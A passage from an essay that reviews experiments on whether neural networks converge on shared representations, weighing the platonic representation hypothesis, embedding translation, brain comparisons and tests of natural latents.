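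Their comparison mixed two differences, because the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They joined all the points in each network's space with links of the smallest possible total length, then counted how many links two networks shared. This measure is global but ignores exact distances, and it also generally rose with model size after the same correction. When they also required the distances to match closely, agreement fell and the trend flattened, both locally and globally.

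The weaker agreement on distances isn't evidence against natural latents, because their definition specifies what information a concept contains but not how far apart a network should place the concept's values.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with strong convergence. The original comparison used only 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so an item's ten nearest neighbours were the closest 1% of the collection. Two networks may choose the same neighbours because the collection contains nothing closer. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the overlap between their neighbours fell from 0.135 on the small collection to 0.008 on a collection of 15 million. For a captioned picture of a car, the vision model may find cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions about the same make. Pairs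 of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections.

When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the larger collections instead, agreement between vision and language networks remained stable. They conclude that the two kinds share broad categories but not fine structure.

They also tested whether the trend continues in newer language models, and found that it doesn't when they measured ability with four tests of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the models in the original study predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or common-sense completion.

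The theory of natural latents would predict some of this. A short caption rarely reveals a car's pose, so pose isn't redundant over the image and the caption, and a language model that sees only the caption can't represent it. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood makes a similar point about cameras with and without colour.

Missing information explains at most part of the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues had the AI model Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, and agreement between vision and language models stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. They then ranked pairs of photographs by how far apart each network placed them. The rankings of vision and language models agreed only 51–58% as well as those of two vision models. Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, the figure was 77–85%, so the disagreement isn't confined to fine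 distinctions. Measured with CKA, which depends mostly on the few largest directions of variation, the figure was 83–92%.

These results are compatible with the networks sharing a concept of "car" but organising cars differently. They don't establish this, because none of the measures identifies a variable in each network and tests whether one variable determines the other.

### Translation without a dictionary

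A map between two networks' embeddings is closer to what the translation theorem describes. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method for learning such a map between two text models without needing the same text embedded by both. It converts each model's embeddings into a shared space, and from there into the other model's space. Training rewards translations that another network can't distinguish from real embeddings and that recover the original embedding when translated back.

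De Blanc's method also relied on round trips, and it couldn't distinguish heads from tails for the coin in the sealed box. Translation between text models could fail in the same way. It can succeed only if the cloud of embeddings has a distinctive enough shape and that shape is roughly the same in both models. Successful translation is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the method works without information about which points correspond.

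But the map translates whole embeddings, so it could work even if the models had no individual concepts in common, just as Alice and Bob could exchange complete records of their coin flips. Both models also learned from human writing. Researchers have matched images to words without paired examples too, but according to Koepke and colleagues, those experiments used restricted collections, such as ones with 100 categories, and the results don't extend to realistic data.

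Shared features are better candidates for shared concepts. In 2023, Amil Dravid and others found individual units, which they called Rosetta Neurons, that respond to the same visual patterns in vision models with different designs, tasks and training data. Huh and colleagues describe them as a common dictionary that the models learned independently. However, a search for matching units finds only the matches. Some units also respond to apparently unrelated things. For example, one responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. We would need to know how much of each network's predictions the shared units account for, which is close to asking whether they mediate.

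Some methods for extracting concepts assume part of what we want to test. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that most recent methods implicitly assume that a single hidden reality generates all the data and that learning recovers it. Methods that look for a dictionary of features also assume that each observation involves only a few of the hidden variables. Finding matching features with such a method supports these assumptions only to the extent that the method could have failed to find any.

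### Networks and brains

Comparisons with brains test whether convergence extends beyond artificial networks. Huh and colleagues review studies in which a network's internal activity resembles brain activity, and others in which people and networks judge the similarity of images alike. They suggest that brains and networks face similar tasks and data. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) cites 2024 work by Hosseini and colleagues linking agreement among networks to how well they predict brain activity. It also introduces a measure of agreement among vision models on a single image, since models and people may represent some images the same way and others differently.

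*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a prediction from the platonic hypothesis. If factors such as size push models towards an ideal representation, and brains have that representation too, then each factor should make models more similar to brains. Testing this is useful because models could become more similar to one another without becoming more similar to brains.

However, predicting brain activity from a network shows only that the network contains the relevant information. The network may also contain much that the brain doesn't, just as Bob's latent can determine Alice's while also recording an unrelated die roll. Gröger and colleagues add that fitting brain data with many dimensions can raise the score without making the model more like a brain.

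People and networks also differ in ways that such scores can miss. Image classifiers often rely on texture where people rely on shape. Wentworth attributes this partly to the design of convolutional networks, which detect repeating local patterns. If he is right, the architecture affects which concepts a network uses even when the images contain both texture and shape information.

### Does the agreement come from the world or from people?

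The networks in these studies learned mostly from photographs people chose to take and text they chose to write. The critic who questioned Wentworth's gas example in February 2026 argues that this, together with similar architectures, is enough to explain the convergence. Even a dataset of satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would reflect human instruments and decisions about what to record. The critic thinks systems trained at other physical scales might converge on something else.

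Shared data isn't necessarily a flaw in the experiments, because the translation theorem requires the agents to agree about some observables, and the hypothesis doesn't predict that minds in different environments will learn the same things. But human data pose a difficulty because they already contain human concepts. When a photographer centres a dog in the frame and a writer names it in the caption, they have already partly separated the dog from its surroundings.

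Huh and colleagues derived one measure of similarity between colours from how often they occur near each other in photographs, and another from language models. Both produced roughly the arrangement that people perceive. The platonic hypothesis predicts this agreement between very different kinds of data. But the people who wrote the text had seen the colours, so the language models may have learned about human colour vision rather than discovering the structure independently.

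Data can't account for everything, since networks trained on the same group task still learned different representations. Some shared features also probably owe little to human choices. Edge detectors, for example, appear in many vision systems, including biological ones, and are an efficient way to describe almost any natural scene, which isn't obviously true of "dog". To separate the explanations, researchers could train networks on recordings that nobody had selected or framed, and see whether concepts such as "dog" or "tree" still appeared.

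Philosophers have also asked whether similarity shows that two representations are about the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies an old puzzle, the disjunction problem, to this question. Suppose an animal's brain enters the same state when it sees a horse and when it sees a cow on a dark night. The state could mean "horse" and sometimes be mistaken, or it could mean "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be right. Correlations between representations can't show which reading is correct. The same problem arose with lonsdaleite, where two definitions of diamond agree on nearly every lump.

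*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different kinds of embedding align, but rejects the platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe networks as converging towards the probability distribution of events in the world. The paper objects that representations can't converge to that distribution, because it isn't itself a representation. Natural latents avoid this objection because the theory compares variables in two agents' models and doesn't need an ideal representation outside both.

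### Tests for natural latents themselves

None of these studies measured mediation or redundancy errors inside the networks. The closest thing to a direct test seems to be a set of simple checks Wentworth ran in 2022 on networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The checks concerned information at a distance, not redundancy or minimal latents, and he gave no figures when he mentioned them in his reply to the 2023 review.

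The reviewers found the lack of major experiments worrying because Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mostly empirical and had expected to start testing it in 2021. He replied that he runs experiments when they help him find the right definitions. He thought it would be hard to tell whether an experiment was measuring the right thing while the details of the theory were unsettled.

That defence is weaker now that natural latents have an exact definition. *The Plan − 2025 Update* outlines an experimental programme in which researchers would train networks with several architectures on images or video of physical systems, work out what each network represents, and check whether the representations converge. Wentworth calls this side of the research wide open. He would ideally know how networks represent structure in general before knowing what the structure is, so that looking inside a network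 could reveal natural abstractions nobody had thought of.

In principle, researchers could already run a more limited test, using the left and right halves of many photographs as the two observables. In each network, they would look for a small internal variable that can be nearly determined from either half alone and that makes the halves nearly independent once its value is known. If two networks each had such a variable and made exactly the same predictions, the theorem would already guarantee that the variables matched. So the experiment would mainly test whether trained networks contain such variables at all, and whether the variables still match when the networks' predictions differ slightly, as they do in practice.
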